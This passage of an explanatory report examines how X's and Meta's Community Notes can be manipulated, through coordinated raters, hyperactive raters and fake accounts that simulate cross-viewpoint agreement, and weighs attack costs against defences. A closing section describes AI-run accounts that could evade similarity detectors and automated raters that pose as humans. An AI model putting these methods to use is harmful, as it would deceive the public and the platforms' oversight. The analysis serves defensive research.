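The identical wording and the timing are good evidence that the five accounts coordinated, but weaker evidence that their votes changed the outcome for any particular note. Notes about politics and notes on influential people's posts lose their status more often than others, and ordinary Conservative supporters could also have voted against these notes. The five accounts sometimes had a fair argument, and they didn't always succeed. Still, five votes can matter when a typical note has only a couple of dozen ratings.

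Organisers can also recruit real people in public. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) described Shadow of Ezra's appeal to its Telegram subscribers and found at least twenty other cases in which that channel or another, The General, asked followers to rate notes on its posts as unhelpful. Only followers who had enrolled as contributors could vote, so a channel's subscriber count greatly overstates its voting power. But those who could vote had real accounts with ordinary histories, so checks for fake accounts wouldn't stop them.

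### A few very active raters

A small group can also have a large influence without breaking any rules. In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo and colleagues reran X's algorithm without the ratings from the ten most active of about 1.3 million raters. Of the 152,565 notes that had qualified to be shown, 4,587 (3%) no longer did. Another 7,768 notes lost their rejected status.

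They also removed larger groups, up to the 10,000 most active raters. That is about 0.8% of all raters, although the paper gives the share as 0.007%. With all 10,000 removed, the overlap between the old and new sets of rejected notes fell to 69% of the notes in either set.

These results don't show that the most active raters are manipulating anything. Removing them also removes a very large number of ratings, which would change some close verdicts no matter who cast them. To separate the effect of who the raters were from the effect of losing so many ratings, the team could have removed the same number at random. Their test also made old notes eligible for a new verdict, although X normally locks a note after two weeks.

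The concentration still matters because very active raters aren't typical. On posts by accounts with a known party leaning, raters as a whole slightly favoured Democrats, but the most active tenth favoured Republicans. Heavy raters also rated posts from a narrower range of accounts, levelling off at about 430 authors, compared with 970 if they had chosen posts at random. A campaign that recruited or imitated a few such raters could affect many notes, and its votes would resemble those of enthusiastic volunteers.

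### Faking agreement between opponents

Community Notes infers people's viewpoints from their past ratings and can't verify that those who appear to disagree really do. One person could therefore control several accounts that appear to hold different views. If those accounts approve the same note, the algorithm may count their votes as agreement between people with opposing views. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) calls this "synthetic consensus". The researchers came from Stanford University and X, and four of them work on Community Notes.

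The researchers used X's historical data up to January 2025 and ran every test in a simulation, without touching any live notes. They took notes less than two weeks old and calculated how many extra ratings each would need to pass the 0.40 threshold. This is the share that would have needed fewer than ten:

| Note's original score | With the range of viewpoints achieved in the simulation | With a wider range of viewpoints |
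|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all notes under the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure is that up to 10.7% of notes scoring below the median could pass with fewer than ten coordinated ratings. For that to happen, some accounts would need more extreme viewpoints than the team's simulated accounts reached. With the viewpoints the simulated accounts did reach, the share was 7.0%.

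Most of the vulnerable notes had middling scores. If the groups in the table contain the same notes, about one in five in the second-lowest quarter were vulnerable, compared with one in a hundred in the lowest quarter. Notes that raters had clearly rejected were safe from an attack this small. The vulnerable notes weren't necessarily false, because Selvam and colleagues used low scores as a sign of poor quality and didn't check the notes' accuracy.

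The results apply only to the core algorithm, without X's other safeguards, and assume that nobody else votes after the attack. In practice, a note attracts many more ratings once X shows it, and those can cause X to hide it again. The attacker would then need more votes to keep the note visible, though many people might already have seen it. The estimates could also be too high, because the researchers used an approximate method that may not find the smallest number of ratings needed.

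Selvam and colleagues found that a handful of coordinated ratings could also push many shown notes back below the core algorithm's threshold. X has a small buffer against this. In some cases, a note that passed at 0.40 stays up until its score falls below 0.39.

They also found that in rare cases an extra "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score. They call this undesirable, since a vote against a note should never help it.

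### What an attack would cost

To compare defences, Selvam and colleagues estimated the cost of manipulating one note:

> cost = preparation + (ratings needed × accounts per counted rating × cost of an account) + (ratings needed × cost of casting a rating)

They estimate that preparation costs close to nothing, an eligible account costs $3 a month, and each rating takes five cents' worth of a person's time. If an attack needs ten ratings and every account's vote counts, the accounts cost $30 and the ratings $0.50, for a total of $30.50.

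Changing one part of the formula at a time shows which defences have the most effect:

| Change | Cost per note |
|---|---|
| None | $30.50 |
| Casting a rating costs twice as much | $31.00 |
| An account costs twice as much | $60.50 |
| The attack needs twice as many ratings | $61.00 |
| Only 1% of accounts get a counted vote on the note | About $3,000 |

Sampling raters has by far the largest effect. If X chose a random 1% of contributors to vote on each note, an attacker would need about 1,000 accounts to have ten of them chosen on average. Honest volunteers wouldn't have to do anything extra, because the system would still have plenty of people to choose from.

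These figures are useful for comparing defences but are only a rough guide to what an attack would cost. An attacker can lower the cost per note by using the same accounts on many notes, but the more often those accounts vote together, the easier they are to detect. The model leaves out the risk of detection and the cost of replacing accounts that X suspends.

### Defences that also slow down good notes

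Most notes are already short of ratings, so X couldn't ignore everyone outside a 1% sample. Instead, it lets contributors rate any note they come across, but also asks some of them to rate particular notes, through notifications and a feed called "Needs Your Help". It then calculates a second score from the requested ratings alone. If the two scores differ by too much, X doesn't show the note.

Attackers can choose which notes to vote on, but not which notes X asks them to rate. A check based on these requested ratings can mislead when there are few of them. If 80% of all raters approve of a note but X requested only five of the ratings, there is about a one in four chance that three or fewer of those five are approvals, which could make a good note look suspicious. With 50 requested ratings, the chance of 60% approval or less is only about one in a thousand. A strict check could therefore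 delay good notes on obscure posts until more people respond to X's requests.

As Selvam and colleagues describe it, the check can only block a note. If a politician's followers vote down a good correction, the ratings X requests may show that other people like it, but X doesn't use that difference to display the note. X could use the difference to find notes that may be under attack and ask more people to rate them.

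X also looks for groups of accounts whose ratings match unusually closely. It can discard their ratings, or recalculate the scores without them and see which notes change most. This is X's most direct defence against organised groups, and discarding ratings can help a good note as well as stop a bad one. However, honest people can also vote alike. Doctors may often agree on vaccine notes because they know the same evidence, and an overly sensitive detector would discard some of the best-informed votes.

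A separate check recalculates each note's score without the most active 0.1% of raters. If the score falls too low, the note needs more ratings. This limits what a few very active raters can promote, but it doesn't help notes they have voted down. It also delays some good notes, because the most active volunteers provide many of the ratings notes need in order to pass.

X requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint line, and sometimes more. This requirement blocks a campaign by one side, but adds little protection against accounts that already appear to be on both sides. It also delays good notes on subjects that interest mainly one side.

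Raising the 0.40 threshold would make attacks harder, but it would also delay or hide more good notes. Puzzles that check whether a rater is human would cost an attacker very little and would annoy volunteers every time they voted. Selvam and colleagues also considered having the algorithm use several lines of disagreement instead of one, but they worry that the algorithm might then reward agreement between people who differ only in their taste for humour or writing style.

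Requirements for joining make fake accounts harder to enroll. X, for example, requires accounts to be at least six months old and accepts phone numbers only from carriers it trusts. Stricter identity checks would make enrolling fake accounts harder still, but would also exclude some legitimate volunteers, including people who can't easily get an accepted number.

Meta (2025) also requires accounts to be six months old and contributors to have either a verified phone number or two-factor authentication. It admits people from its waiting list gradually and at random, so an organiser who wants ten accounts admitted may have to apply with many more and can't control when they get in. Like sampling, this makes manipulation harder, but only at the point of admission, because an admitted account can rate many notes. Meta also limits how fast accounts can act and blocks links that seriously break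 its rules.

The Oversight Board's *Community Notes Policy Advisory Opinion* still warned that coordinated disinformation networks might abuse Meta's notes, particularly as the programme expands abroad. If a government pressures or pays real people to vote, those people may meet every entry requirement.

X's published code and ratings make it easier to prepare an attack, but independent researchers also used them to find the weaknesses. Outsiders need ratings data to look for groups like the one in the British election. On Meta's platforms, they have to rely on the company to find such groups.

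### What AI changes

AI could make it cheaper to run many accounts, but each account still needs a phone number. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that sellers charged an average of $0.10 to verify a fake account on X in the year to July 2025. That price is for an ordinary account, and the cheapest numbers often don't work. A note contributor also needs an older account and a number from a trusted carrier, so Selvam and colleagues estimate a higher price of $3.

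If an eligible account cost only ten cents, manipulating a note would cost $1.50 under the formula, or about $100 with 1% sampling. Sampling therefore works best when accounts are hard to obtain. Automating the votes would save at most 50 cents of the original $30.50. AI would probably save more on building a believable history for each account, a cost the formula doesn't count separately.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) warns that AI-run accounts could escape detectors that look for suspiciously similar behaviour. The paper is mainly about accounts that post and talk to people, where human-sounding language is a big advantage. A rating contains much less information: a vote, perhaps a few ticked reasons, and the time. AI could vary each account's interests, timing and past votes, but the accounts would still have to vote the same way on the notes they were meant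 to influence. That pattern would become clearer as they targeted more notes.

AI-written notes may make the vote easier to manipulate even if no AI votes. Selvam and colleagues found that notes with more ratings are generally harder to push over the threshold. But ratings per note have fallen by about a third as AI writers have submitted more notes. Unless X directs more ratings to vulnerable notes, each fake vote may now have more influence.

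X seems to remove more fake accounts than its competitors. The trade publication PPC Land's *Cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises* reports on a test in which X removed 82% of identified fake accounts, compared with 39% for Facebook and 4% for TikTok. After four weeks, X had also removed 57% of the fake engagement that the testers had bought. The test didn't cover note ratings, but detection that slow would come too late to protect a note, because a note's status locks after two weeks and most reposts happen within a day.

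X can find very large bot networks. In August 2026 it said it had found about 200,000 Chinese bot accounts, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*, which is more than the roughly 73,000 needed to reach 12% of the raters in a typical month. But the article describes accounts that posted and amplified content, and doesn't say that any of them had enrolled to rate notes.

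AI could also help X recognise suspicious votes. X already has models that predict whether raters will approve a note, so it could look more closely when the actual votes differ greatly from the prediction. Some of those differences would be legitimate, for example when raters have information that the model lacks. It would therefore be safer to request more human ratings than to replace the vote with the model's prediction. Nobody has published a test of how well this would work.

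A search of the web and recent news found no documented case of AI-run accounts rating notes, but this is weak evidence that none exist. Purnell could separate AI-written notes from the rest because X's public data identify official AI writers. No notes programme offers a public interface for submitting ratings automatically, so an automated rater would have to pose as a person, and nothing in the data would label its votes as AI. Researchers could still look for groups of accounts that vote together on X, though they might not be able to tell whether software or people controlled them.
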